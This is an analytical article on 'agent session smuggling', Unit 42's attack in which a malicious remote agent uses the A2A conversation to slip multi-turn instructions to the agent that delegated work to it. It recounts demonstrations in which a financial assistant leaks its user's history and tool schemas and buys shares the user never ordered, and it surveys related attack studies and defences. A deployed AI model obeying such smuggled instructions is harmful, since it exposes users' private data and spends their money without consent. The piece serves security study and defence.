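# Agent session smuggling: Unit 42's attack on agent-to-agent communication

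## What is agent session smuggling, and how does it work?

Agent session smuggling is an attack on AI agents that delegate work to one another. A malicious agent accepts a task, uses the open conversation about that task to slip extra instructions to the agent that delegated it, and then delivers the work as expected. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described and named the attack on 31 October 2025. In the group's two demonstrations, a financial assistant leaked its user's conversation history and bought shares the user had not ordered.

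An agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through tools, which are software functions it can call, such as a web search or an order to buy stock. The model chooses each step based on its input, which mixes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the tools' results. Prompt injection exploits this mix when someone other than the user or operator gets text into the input and the model follows it as an instruction. A familiar example is an email or web page that contains a command.

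Unit 42 considers a malicious agent a more serious threat than a command hidden in an email because the agent can hold a conversation, change its approach and build false trust over several exchanges. The wording of a hidden command stays the same even if the model ignores it. Developers also often design agents to trust the agents they collaborate with, which gives a malicious agent an advantage from the start.

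### The parts of A2A that the attack uses

Unit 42 worked with Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that agents use to delegate tasks to one another. Google introduced it in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation took over its governance that June, according to *A2ABREAK*, a security analysis of the protocol by Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026).

In the protocol, a client agent acts for the user and delegates a task over the network to a remote agent, which may well belong to a different company. The client learns what a remote agent offers by fetching its AgentCard, a file that states the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The remote agent's operator writes the card, and the protocol cannot check that the listed skills are real.

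The client then sends a message. According to A2A's *Life of a Task*, the remote agent can reply with a message, which suits quick exchanges, or open a task, a tracked piece of work with an identifier and a state. In version 0.2.1 of the A2A specification, from May 2025, a task moves from "submitted" to "working" and ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. It can also pause at "input-required" when the remote agent needs something more from the client or the user. The client supplies it in a new message with the same task identifier, and the work resumes. Lotfi and colleagues, who turned the specification into a formal model of 37 states and 76 transitions, note that this loop may repeat without bound.

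Another identifier, the contextId, groups the messages and tasks of one conversation. Version 1.0 of the A2A specification, the current version, lets a remote agent use the contextId to keep the conversation's history and its own model's working context between exchanges. These connected messages are the "session" in the attack's name. A completed task cannot restart, but the client can continue the session by opening a new task under the same contextId.

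A design principle that A2A calls opaque execution also makes the attack easier. Agents cooperate using the skills they declare and the messages they exchange, and neither sees the other's plans, memory or tools. This is useful to companies, which can offer an agent's services without exposing how it works. But it also means that a client cannot check what the remote agent does with a task, or why it is asking a question. An honest research service that needs to know an investor's time horizon looks the same from outside as a dishonest one trying to get account details, because both pause the task and send a question.

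### The attack step by step

Unit 42 describes the attack in three steps:

1. The client agent opens a session by sending the remote agent a normal request.
2. While it is processing the request, the remote agent sends the client extra instructions, over several turns.
3. The remote agent returns the answer that the client was expecting, which completes the transaction.

The last step does much to hide the attack, because the user gets what they asked for and has no particular reason to look into how it was produced.

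In the middle step, the remote agent can reach the client only through a channel that the client has set up. Under version 0.2.1 of A2A, every operation begins with a web request from the client, and the remote agent responds. Two features let the remote agent send updates without a new request for each one. With streaming, the client opens one connection and receives a series of updates over it. With push notifications, which A2A's guide recommends for very long tasks, the remote agent posts updates to an address that the client gave it beforehand, including notice that a task requires input. In both cases, the conversation goes no further unless the client sends another message.

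The smuggled instructions therefore arrive as replies. For example, a client might ask for market news and get back a question or a demand for an extra processing step. The client's software places that text in the model's input. If the model complies, it writes an answer or calls one of its own tools, and the result goes back to the remote agent as the next message. The remote agent then replies with its next question. Once it has obtained what the attacker wants, it sends the news.

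In this description of the attack, the client agent carries out every harmful action with its own tools and permissions. The remote agent neither has nor needs access to the user's brokerage account. According to *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the Japanese edition of Unit 42's report, the remote agent's only tool in the tests was Google search, and the function that bought the shares belonged to the financial assistant.

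The account above is an interpretation of the protocol and the published logs, as Unit 42 does not spell out the mechanism this way. The logs are consistent with it. In the data-leak test, the financial assistant's record of the exchange alternates between calls and responses. It is unclear which task state the malicious agent used. Input-required is the obvious candidate, but a plain message containing a question would also have worked, as would a "completed" task whose text asked for a follow-up under the same contextId. This matters because a client that watched only for input-required pauses would miss the other two.

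### The four properties Unit 42 claims

Unit 42 characterises the attack as stateful, multi-turn, adaptive and undetectable to end users.

Using several turns helps because the session is stateful. The remote agent keeps the session's history, so a later message can build on what an earlier one obtained, and a question that would look odd at the start of a conversation looks less odd after five reasonable ones. Unit 42 cites *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, as evidence that gradual attacks are harder to stop. That paper is about people who talk a model out of its safety training over several turns, so it makes the claim plausible for attacks between agents but does not measure it for them.

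If a language model drives the remote agent, it can adapt the attack by basing each instruction on the client's last answer and any information it has gathered about the user. This makes the attack stronger, but a simple script with a fixed list of questions could also carry out the three steps. The script would presumably fail more often when the client answered unexpectedly.

"Undetectable" is too strong a word for the attack. Unit 42 uses it because users of a typical chat product see only the client agent's final response. In Unit 42's own tests, however, the developer interface displayed every intermediate exchange, and the client's activity log recorded them. Users miss the exchanges because of how products present an agent's work, which is a real weakness in those products. But the attacker does nothing to hide the exchanges, and an operator who keeps logs can read the whole conversation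 afterwards.

### Why it matters who runs the agents

Unit 42 reports no vulnerability in A2A itself, and the attack could in principle work in any system whose agents hold stateful conversations. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when all the agents are inside a single trust boundary, meaning that one administrator controls them and they trust each other by default. Its examples are multi-agent systems built with LangGraph or Google's Agent Development Kit, two frameworks for writing agents.

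In a system like that, the same administrator chooses every agent's model, instructions and tools, and can read the logs at both ends of a conversation. An attacker has to get into the system before they can use a malicious agent there. This lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because an agent inside the boundary might read a web page containing malicious instructions and pass them on to other agents that trust it.

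A2A is designed to let agents from different organisations work together, so an attacker can simply run their own agent. To begin the attack, according to Unit 42, they need to persuade a victim agent to connect to it.

### Could the same thing happen over MCP?

Unit 42 argues that the attack exploits A2A "in ways that are not possible in MCP". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting a model to tools and data. An MCP server provides the tools, and an application calls them on the model's behalf.

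According to Unit 42, the two protocols share several threats. An attacker can plant instructions in the description of a tool or agent, imitate the name of a legitimate one, or craft its parameters to extract private data. A server or agent can also turn malicious after behaving well at first. Unit 42 distinguishes session smuggling from these threats for two reasons. MCP servers are generally stateless, running isolated tool calls without keeping a session history. They are also typically static and deterministic, because no AI model drives them.

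This is a reasonable description of the usual MCP server in late 2025, but it is inaccurate about what the protocol allowed. According to the release-candidate notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a client making a tool call over the web in the November 2025 version first had to establish a session. The server then issued a session identifier, which every later request had to carry. When the maintainers replaced this design in 2026, the release post of the Model Context Protocol (2026) described the old one as a "bidirectional stateful protocol".

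Bidirectional communication matters as much as statefulness here. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a page of developer documentation, a server could open its own request to the client while handling a tool call. For example, it could use elicitation to ask the user for information, or sampling to have the client's model write a response to text that the server supplied. In this respect, an MCP server could do more than an A2A remote agent, which can only respond.

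Neither feature reproduces the attack exactly. Elicitation shows its question to the user, which a smuggler wants to avoid, and sampling returns text to the server without making the client's agent act on it. But a malicious MCP server would not need either feature. An ordinary tool result is also text in the model's input, and it can include a request to call the tool again with more detail. The server's owner can store earlier calls and use a language model to write the results. From the client model's side, this is the same loop of call and response as in Unit 42's A2A logs.

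The 28 July 2026 version of MCP, released after the report, removed protocol-level sessions and the opening handshake, according to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request is now self-contained, and servers can no longer initiate requests to the client. Sampling still works, but the maintainers have deprecated it and advise against using it in new projects.

A server can still go back and forth with a client, even though this design sounds like the stateless protocol Unit 42 described. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) lets a server answer a tool call with a result marked "input_required", almost exactly A2A's term, and a list of what it needs. The client collects the answers and makes the original call again. The server can repeat this until it has everything it needs. It can also keep information between calls, either in a string that the client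 must return unchanged and must not inspect, or through an identifier that the model passes from one call to the next.

The rules let the server ask only for kinds of input that the client has declared it supports, and only in response to three types of request, including tool calls. But they don't require its questions to relate to what the user wanted. Going stateless may make these exchanges more common. Supabase, a database company that runs its MCP server without sessions, told the maintainers that the new pattern lets it offer elicitation, which it could not easily do before.

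Lotfi and colleagues distinguish the protocols by the trust that each assumes. They describe MCP servers as subordinate tool providers under the full control of the host application, and A2A remote agents as autonomous peers with hidden internals. "Full control" overstates the host's power over a server on someone else's machines, because the host can decide which of the server's tools the model may call but does not control the code behind them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts more than 950 MCP servers in the directory for its Claude products.

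Unit 42's contrast with MCP still partly holds, because smuggled questions are easier to pass off as normal business over A2A. A developer who builds an A2A client expects the other agent to ask questions in free text, and builds the client to answer them. An MCP search tool that starts asking about the user's portfolio is behaving strangely, so a developer has less reason to let the model answer.

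## What did Unit 42's two demonstrations show?

Both of Unit 42's demonstrations began with a routine request for market news. One ended in a data leak and the other in a share purchase the user had not ordered. Unit 42 published log extracts from both, so readers can follow the attack row by row, but it did not report how often the attack succeeds. The best available evidence on success rates comes from other researchers' tests of similar attacks.

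### The two agents

According to the Japanese edition of its report, Unit 42 built both agents with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), adapting Google's samples, and connected them over A2A. The victim, a financial assistant, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had four tools: get_portfolio and get_profile read the user's data, and buy_stock and sell_stock made trades. The attacker was a research assistant whose stated job was to find and summarise company news. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model from the same family, so the attack didn't need a stronger model than the victim's.

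### The first demonstration: leaking the conversation

The user first asked the financial assistant for their portfolio and profile, and then for a briefing on AI market news. The user's holdings were therefore already part of the conversation when the assistant delegated the news request.

Row 10 of the financial assistant's activity log is the request to the research assistant. Rows 11 to 27 alternate between function calls and function responses, as the research assistant asks harmless-looking clarification questions and the financial assistant answers them. There are roughly eight of these round trips before the news arrives in row 28.

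Unit 42 tried to extract the chat history, the system instructions (the operator's standing orders to the model), the list of available tools, and the tools' schemas, which specify the inputs each tool takes. Afterwards, the research assistant's log contained the victim's capabilities, the tool schemas and the entire session history. Unit 42 also writes that the victim disclosed its "system configuration", but doesn't say whether this included the system instructions word for word.

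The history is the most damaging item for the user because it held their financial data. The schemas are harmless by themselves, but an attacker can use them to learn which function to request and what arguments to give it.

In an ordinary chat product, the user would have seen their portfolio, their profile and a news briefing.

### The second demonstration: buying the shares

This test assumes that the attacker already knows the victim's tools, either from public information or from an attack like the first one. The user again asked for news, and row 7 of the log shows the assistant delegating the request. The research assistant replied with extra processing requirements unrelated to news. Rows 8 to 11 show four actions that the user had not requested, which resulted in the assistant buying ten shares without asking for the user's approval. Row 12 is the news summary, which is all the user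 of a typical chatbot would have seen.

Unit 42 does not say what the four actions were. If this log has the same format as the first, with calls and responses on separate rows, they could be the arrival of a smuggled instruction, the call to buy_stock, its confirmation and a message back to the research assistant. If so, the second demonstration may have been little more than a single injected command that came from an agent instead of a web page, whereas the first clearly involved a long exchange.

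### How far this evidence goes

Unit 42 calls the demonstrations proofs of concept, which require only one success each. The article doesn't report a success rate or the number of trials, so it's unclear how reliably the attacks work. It also doesn't compare them with a version in which the research assistant put everything into one message, so it's unclear whether the extra turns helped. Unit 42 also built the victim assistant, and adding a few lines to its standing instructions about what to keep private might have changed the result.

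Unit 42 reports results for only one victim model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and other tests suggest that it was relatively easy to attack. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 8.5% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 4.8% for Kimi K2, a Chinese model of similar ability. Attacks on the Claude and GPT families succeeded notably less often than attacks on the others.

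Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the attack in the wild when it published the report in October 2025, but it still considered the risk realistic.

### Would a victim connect to a malicious agent?

Unit 42 supplied both agents, so its demonstrations skip the step of getting a victim to connect. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that step in *A2ASecBench*. They used the A2A project's official sample system, in which a host agent delegates to three remote agents. They adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance, and ran six attacks on it.

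One of the six was AgentCard spoofing. An agent looking for a partner had to pick out the genuine AgentCard from among ten altered copies. Averaged over several models, it failed about 82% of the time in each domain, only slightly better than the 91% failure rate of picking at random. A real directory might not contain ten forgeries for every genuine card, but the result suggests that models can't reliably tell a genuine card from a forgery by reading them.

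The other five attacks succeeded in every trial. None of them is session smuggling, although three come near it:

- In capability cloaking, a remote agent has hidden functions that its card doesn't mention. Adding one such agent cut the system's score on ordinary finance tasks from 0.962 to 0.749. The attack counted as a success if the system remained unaware of the cloaked agent, which is a low bar if nothing in the system is looking for one.
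- In artifact-triggered script injection, a malicious remote agent returns a document with code hidden in it. The test counted a success once a marker in the document reached the client agent.
- Half-open task flooding uses A2A's input-required state, but in the opposite direction. The attacker sends many requests that make remote agents ask for more information, and never answers, which ties up their capacity.

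These results show that the sample system accepts what a remote agent sends with very little checking. No remote agent in the tests persuaded a client to misuse the client's own tools.

### Do agents trust each other by default?

To support its point about trust between agents, Unit 42 links to *The Dark Side of LLMs* by Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025). The version it links to tested whether 17 models would install malware on the computer they were running on. 41.2% of the models ran the command to install it when it was in text given to them directly, 52.9% when it was in a document they retrieved from a database, and 82.4% when another agent passed it on.

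The two tests differed in more than who was asking, so this result may be weaker support than it looks. In the direct test, the researchers asked the model to judge whether the text was malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. In the test with two agents, the second agent's only job was to carry out the first one's instructions. The second agent may have obeyed because of that role rather than because the request came from another agent.

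A later version of the study weakens the contrast. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts on 18 models, up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. They found 17 of the 18 vulnerable to the direct attack and all 18 vulnerable to commands from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Unit 42 attacked, did behave as Unit 42 would predict in one respect. It resisted the command in a retrieved document but ran it when it came from another agent.

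This study also differs from session smuggling in which agent gives the orders. In the study, the agent that delegated work instructed the agent that received it, as is normal in delegation. In session smuggling, the agent that received the work instructs the one that delegated it. A model might well be more suspicious of such instructions, but the study did not test this.

A 2026 finding by Pillar Security is closer to the study than to session smuggling. In Google's own ADK repository, a low-privilege agent could be used to trigger a privileged one. A stricter rule about who may trigger the privileged agent would address that problem. That rule wouldn't help the financial assistant, which started the conversation itself and had to read the replies to get its news.

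### What is new beyond prompt injection?

A smuggled instruction is still a prompt injection, but Unit 42 considers the attack new because the instruction comes from an agent that can adapt over several turns.

The idea of one agent attacking another through conversation predates October 2025. Earlier that year, Abdelnabi and colleagues had tried a handful of such attacks on a travel-planning assistant, according to *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025). Unit 42 added to this by naming the technique and showing that it worked over a protocol that companies were adopting.

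Later tests mostly support Unit 42's view that adaptation makes the attack stronger. Fixed commands now rarely work on the first attempt. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), they succeeded in 0 to 2.2% of cases on AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents with tools, with models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The rate rose to between 3.4% and 16.4% when the injected goal was close to the user's task and led to an incorrect result. A clarification question about an investor's portfolio is arguably of this second kind, while an order to buy shares in the middle of a news request is not.

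Revising the attack makes a larger difference. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, the original injections worked on at most 4% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, each able to build on the agent's earlier behaviour, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against five other models. Attacks that only had to alter the agent's answer were easier than those that had to change something in an application, as a share purchase does, which succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5.

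An attacker in a live session doesn't get 64 fresh attempts, so these figures are probably too high for a single conversation. But someone who runs a popular remote agent interacts with many clients, and can also practice on a copy of the victim's model beforehand.

### Does a longer conversation help the attacker?

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) studied some elements of the attack separately. They had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as getting a defender to reveal a password or accept a forged document. The attackers succeeded at most 1% of the time in the first round. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

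The defender in these contests started fresh each round, while the attacker remembered everything. In a smaller test on three scenarios, attackers with a record of their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without one won none, although both had 15 attempts.

Giving the defender a memory lowered the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%, and to 15% when the researchers also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing dialogue. This complicates Unit 42's account that a stateful session favours the attacker. The remote agent benefits from remembering what the client has said, but a client that remembers the whole exchange may be better able to notice where it is heading. The result is suggestive at best, because each condition had only 54 contests and the defenders had no real tools.

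*APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that authorise payments, is the closest of these to the stock purchase. Forging a receipt worked far more often over several turns, succeeding 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts but only once in 2,184 single-turn ones. Other techniques gained little from the extra turns. False claims of authority succeeded 5 times in 18,885 single-turn attempts and 13 times in 17,666 multi-turn ones, and emotional manipulation never worked in either. If this holds more widely, the number of turns matters less than whether the attacker has a technique that needs several.

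### How often do attacks between agents succeed?

*ConVerse*, which appeared within weeks of Unit 42's report, comes closest to measuring what Unit 42 demonstrated. In each test, an assistant with access to a user's emails, calendar and financial records plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with an outside agent that represents a service provider. The outside agent is malicious and tries to extract private details or get the assistant to do something the user doesn't want, always with a plausible reason. In one case, it suggests cancelling the user's medical appointment to make house-hunting less stressful. The attack typically comes in the second or third turn, once the two agents have made some progress on the task.

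Gomaa and colleagues wrote 864 attacks and tested seven models. On the travel tasks, the success rates were:

| Model | Private data leaked | Unwanted action or choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leak like the one in Unit 42's first demonstration looks common, and an unwanted action like the one in the second looks less common but far from rare. The comparison is inexact because about 61% of the attacks in the second column's category were attempts to upsell, which is milder than an unauthorised trade. Also, more than a third of the privacy attacks sought details that the provider needed in some form, so the assistant's mistake was to be too specific. But when attacks sought information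 with no bearing on the task, Claude Sonnet 4 still leaked it in 58% of them on the insurance tasks and 72% on the real-estate ones.

The more capable models tended to leak more. GPT-5 completed nearly all of its planning tasks and had the highest leak rate, whereas Claude Haiku 3.5 left about a third of the required parts of its plans undone. An assistant that readily answers a provider's questions makes better plans, but a smuggler exploits the same readiness.

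All seven models are now old. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) gives some idea of how newer ones respond to social engineering, the tricks that human fraudsters use. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, attempts to manipulate personal agents this way succeeded 11.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 14.3% against Kimi K3 and 34.8% against GLM 5.3 Flash. On average, the agents recognised an attack between the 32nd and 40th rounds, while Unit 42's whole first demonstration took about eight round trips.

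## Is the protocol at fault, and how have its makers responded?

Unit 42 blames the attack on the trust between agents, not on A2A, and says this trust would expose any protocol that keeps state across a conversation. The demonstrations fit this view. As far as the published logs show, the research assistant did nothing that A2A forbids. It sent text as part of a job the financial assistant had given it, and the protocol delivered the text as designed.

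Google, the A2A project and the Linux Foundation do not appear to have replied publicly to the report. One reason may be that Unit 42 gave them nothing specific to fix. Google revised its documentation after Unit 42 shared findings from separate research on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI. The session smuggling report mentions no such contact, only that Palo Alto Networks shared the findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security organisations that exchange information about attacks.

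These bodies have published guidance on the wider problem of untrustworthy agents and inputs, both before and after Unit 42's report, but none of it is a response to session smuggling.

### Guidance before and after October 2025

In June 2025, Google (2025) published a general paper on agent security with questions for developers. One is whether an agent can clearly tell a user's trusted input from possibly untrusted input. Another is whether users can inspect, approve and revoke an agent's permissions. The financial assistant in Unit 42's tests would have done badly on both.

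Palo Alto Networks had already published *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a security guide to A2A by Fu, Chen and colleagues. The guide is undated but must be older than Unit 42's report, which links to it. Its credits list two people as a "Google coordination team", though it's unclear what they contributed. Fu, Chen and colleagues call the protocol "robust and secure by design" and compare it to HTTPS, the standard for secure web connections, where safety also depends on how people build the software at each end. They don't describe session smuggling, but they warn that a compromised remote agent might write its responses to mislead client agents. They recommend validating and sanitising all agent inputs and responses.

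Google's later advice is more concrete. *Building secure multi-agent systems on Google Cloud*, an undated guide by Kannan, Sizemore and Herriford that seems to be from 2026, recommends treating every model and tool as a possible source of prompt injection or data theft. Its example is a system of three agents that handles warranty claims. Messages between the agents must pass through a gateway, ordinary code checks the data that one agent returns before another uses it, and a person must approve each replacement order. But one company runs all three agents, and the agent that looks up warranties can reply with a short status such as "Covered". An outside agent that researches news has to reply in free text, which is much harder to check.

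A2A became a hosted project of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in August 2026. The foundation says more than 150 organisations back the protocol (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Two weeks later, and ten months after Unit 42's report, it published the security half of a builder's guide, *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Ghumare advises developers to treat the AgentCard as untrusted input, since its text ends up in a model's context. He draws on Palo Alto Networks' earlier guide but doesn't mention session smuggling, and his warning about untrusted input covers the card but not the messages that follow. If developers take only one security measure, he wants them to check the card's signature, though he notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the organisation behind it should get the work.

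The clearest official warning about messages is a disclaimer on sample code. According to the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Samples* (2025), developers of production systems should treat any agent outside their direct control as potentially untrusted and everything it sends as untrusted input, including its card, messages, artifacts (the files or other results it delivers) and task statuses. This covers every route a smuggled instruction could take. The project created the repository in May 2025 and the disclaimer was there by April 2026, so it's unclear whether the disclaimer came before or after Unit 42's report.

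The project's own samples haven't always followed this advice. Fu and colleagues reproduce a sample host agent's standing instructions, which include the descriptions from every remote agent's card. The notice warns against doing this unless the developer sanitises the text first. Li, Chu and colleagues successfully attacked a version of these samples.

### What the specification requires

Version 1.0 of the specification came out on 12 March 2026, according to AuthZed, a company that sells authorization software. Although this was more than four months after Unit 42's report, the specification's security section has no warning that a remote agent's messages may contain instructions.

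The section's rules on input concern its form. Under A2A, agents must validate all input parameters, should limit the size of messages and files, and should reject unexpected file types. A smuggled question is short, well-formed text, so it meets all of these requirements.

A client that receives a push notification must check that it is authentic and should check that it refers to a task the client created. Neither check would stop session smuggling, because the message comes from the agent the client gave the task to and concerns that task. The section also recommends monitoring for unusual patterns, such as rapid task creation and excessive cancellations. The eight or so exchanges in Unit 42's first demonstration would not fit either pattern.

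The closest thing to a rule about injected instructions appears outside the security section, in the registration details for A2A's media type, the label that identifies A2A data on the web. It is that implementations "MUST sanitize user-provided content to prevent injection attacks". In A2A messages, the client has the role "user" and the remote agent has the role "agent". Read literally, the rule protects the remote agent from the client, but in this attack the remote agent is the attacker.

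A broader reading would cover both directions but still give developers little idea of what to do. Software can make a malicious database command harmless by neutralising its special characters, but a plain-English question about a user's portfolio has no such characters to neutralise.

### Who should prevent the attack?

The case for leaving this to applications is that a protocol can't interpret the messages it carries. A research service may or may not have a good reason to ask about an investor's holdings, depending on what the investor wanted. The client has that information, but the protocol only delivers the request and the question as text. A rule against irrelevant questions would be hard to write and even harder to test.

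This division of labour is found throughout A2A's design. Red Hat (2025) explains that A2A treats agents as standard enterprise applications. The web connection carries their identity, and clients obtain their credentials outside the protocol. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents, says that A2A standardises when an agent asks for authorization but leaves the meaning of the answer to the implementation, the credential issuer or an extension.

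The comparison with HTTPS is reasonable, since HTTPS doesn't make a web page safe either. But browsers provide much of the protection on the web, with strict barriers between a page and the user's other data. A language model has no equally reliable barrier between the text it should read and the instructions it should follow, so an A2A client can't rely on its model for protection the way a website's visitor relies on the browser.

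Critics of A2A are more concerned with what developers will do in practice. Lotfi and colleagues object that the specification makes critical security controls, including the signature on an AgentCard, recommended or optional. A developer can skip these and still meet every mandatory requirement. *Google's A2A Protocol Has Zero Defenses Against Prompt Injection*, an article by the security vendor Grith, makes the same complaint about user consent, which the protocol doesn't require before a remote agent processes sensitive data. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* expects many developers to treat input as untrusted, but predicts that attackers will count on weak or missing protection against prompt injection and will sometimes be right.

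The defenders are right that A2A can't detect a smuggled instruction, but that doesn't explain why the warning about untrusted messages is in a notice on sample code and not in the specification. The specification already has mandatory rules that no protocol can enforce, such as complying with data protection law. It could also require clients to treat a remote agent's messages as untrusted. This rule wouldn't stop the attack by itself, but it would make the client developer's responsibility explicit and give security reviewers something to check.

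### A proposal for explicit consent

Some researchers wanted the protocol to protect data better before Unit 42 published its report. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, July 2025) suggested seven changes to protect sensitive data. One was a "consent" field in messages or tasks. An agent would need the user's explicit approval before sharing sensitive data, and the request would have to state the type of data, the purpose and the recipient.

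Their example is a holiday booking. Under the existing protocol, as they describe it, the user's agent might give a booking agent a payment token that stays valid for hours or days, and the user's whole calendar, including medical appointments. Under their proposal, the agent first asks whether it may share the dates when the user is free. It then asks the user to approve $1,000 for the hotel, $500 for the flight and $50 for the taxi. The bank issues a token that lasts five minutes and covers only those payments, which it confirms with the user by text message or biometric check. The proposal groups the payments into one request because people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading.

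In Unit 42's first demonstration, this rule would have required the financial assistant to ask the user before sending their portfolio to a news service, a request many users would find strange. But the rule would work only if the assistant identified the data as sensitive, and it might not classify its tool schemas that way.

The consent field would help less in the second demonstration, where the harm came from a purchase and not from sharing data. Another of the seven changes, strong customer authentication for sensitive transactions, would help more there if it covered share trades.

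Grith describes a version of the proposal in which agents request consent through a dedicated task state instead of the general input-required state. Grith says it has not been adopted into the specification.

### The flaws that A2ABREAK found

In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues reported 11 vulnerabilities in version 1.0 of A2A, using the formal model described earlier. Unit 42's statement that its research revealed no vulnerability in the protocol covers only that research.

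The researchers used language models to turn the specification into 929 structured statements and to build the formal model from them. They then searched the model for sequences of permitted steps that would break one of the specification's security goals. Five runs produced 17 candidates. An automated check rejected one, and the researchers' review removed a duplicate and four attacks that existing rules would prevent. The formal model seems to have been important, because when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it for attacks, none of its nine suggestions passed the same check.

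The 11 flaws arise at four stages of an interaction:

- **Finding an agent:** Nobody has to verify the skills on an AgentCard, and there is a gap in how clients decide which signing keys to trust.
- **Starting a task:** One client can enter another client's context.
- **Running a task:** Updates can keep arriving after a client has lost access, and results sent in pieces lack an integrity check. Simultaneous requests can exploit the delay between a permission check and the action it allows. The address for push notifications can also go unverified.
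- **Pausing a task:** Permissions can grow beyond their intended scope, and the original user's identity can get lost as agents pass work along. Agents can also end up waiting for each other in a circle, and a paused task has no time limit.

Lotfi and colleagues assumed that every party follows all the mandatory and recommended rules and turns on every optional safeguard. The flaws they found therefore suggest that A2A would still have gaps even if all its existing safeguards were mandatory.

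Session smuggling is not one of the study's 11 attacks. The study probably would have excluded it, because an attack counted only if it violated a security goal stated in the specification, and the security section sets no goal for what a remote agent may ask in its messages. The false skill claims come closest, because they could help a malicious agent be chosen for a task.

The researchers reported to the A2A maintainers the two flaws they considered most severe, and proposed fixes. The first is that identity can be lost along a chain of agents, so a user may be unable to tell which agent sent an authorization request. The second is entry into another client's context, which they call cross-client context injection. The A2A Technical Steering Committee has responded, and Lotfi and colleagues write that they are working with it to address the problems in the specification. They don't say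 which changes the committee has accepted.

Cross-client context injection also involves a shared conversation, but unlike in session smuggling, the attacker is outside the conversation and deceives the remote agent. Suppose two companies use the same honest remote agent. If one learns the contextId of the other's conversation, it can start a new task under that identifier. The remote agent may then answer using the other company's history, and the intruder's messages become part of that history and can distort later answers.

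A protocol rule can address this, because software can check who owns a context. Lotfi and colleagues propose tying each contextId to the client that created it and rejecting any other client that lacks the owner's permission. In a machine-checked model, adding such a rule closed the gap. The A2A specification already requires servers to check authorization on every operation, but the researchers say its detailed requirements cover only tasks, not who owns a context.

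The same rule would not stop session smuggling, because the client itself starts the conversation with the malicious agent, and that agent runs the server that would check ownership.

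## Would the proposed defences stop it?

None of Unit 42's four proposed defences would reliably stop both the data leak and the share purchase. Asking the user for approval should stop the purchase. The leak is harder to prevent because the financial assistant has to exchange messages with the research assistant to get the news. Limiting the financial assistant's data and tools during the task would do more to prevent the leak, but this is not one of the four defences.

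Palo Alto Networks sells security products for AI systems, and Unit 42's report advertises them alongside the four defences. The report includes no test of whether the products or the defences stop the attack.

### Asking the user through a separate channel

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence. When the model tries to take a sensitive action, the framework that runs the agent pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm. The request has to be out-of-band, meaning it goes through a channel the model can't influence, such as a push notification or a fixed part of the app. If the model wrote the request, a smuggled instruction could make it describe a share purchase as a routine step.

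Requiring user confirmation would interrupt the purchase in Unit 42's test, as long as the developer had marked buy_stock as sensitive. A user who had only asked for news would see a request to buy ten shares and would probably refuse. The defence is weaker if the user is already trading, because a smuggled order could arrive among the user's own. It also depends on which transactions the developer considers large enough to need confirmation. Google recommends explicit confirmation for "significant financial transactions", and an order for ten cheap shares might not count.

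In outline, AGNTCY's access control system lets administrators write rules that allow or deny an agent's calls to particular tools, and flag a rule as needing approval. A flagged call waits while a notification goes to a registered device, showing the caller, the recipient and the tool. For a share order, the user would also need to see the stock and the number of shares. An approval should cover only the exact operation that the user saw, as Kumar (2026) concludes in *Loopjacking* from tests of several approval systems.

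The leak has no such obvious moment to interrupt, because the assistant had already read the portfolio at the user's request and disclosed the data in ordinary messages to an agent it was supposed to be talking to. A rule based on tool names can't distinguish a message about news topics from one containing the portfolio, because the assistant sends both the same way. A2A doesn't help because, as AGNTCY points out, its messages have no field naming the operation they request. To stop the leak, the framework would have to treat disclosure as sensitive and check the contents of every outgoing message, much as the consent proposal by Louck and colleagues would require.

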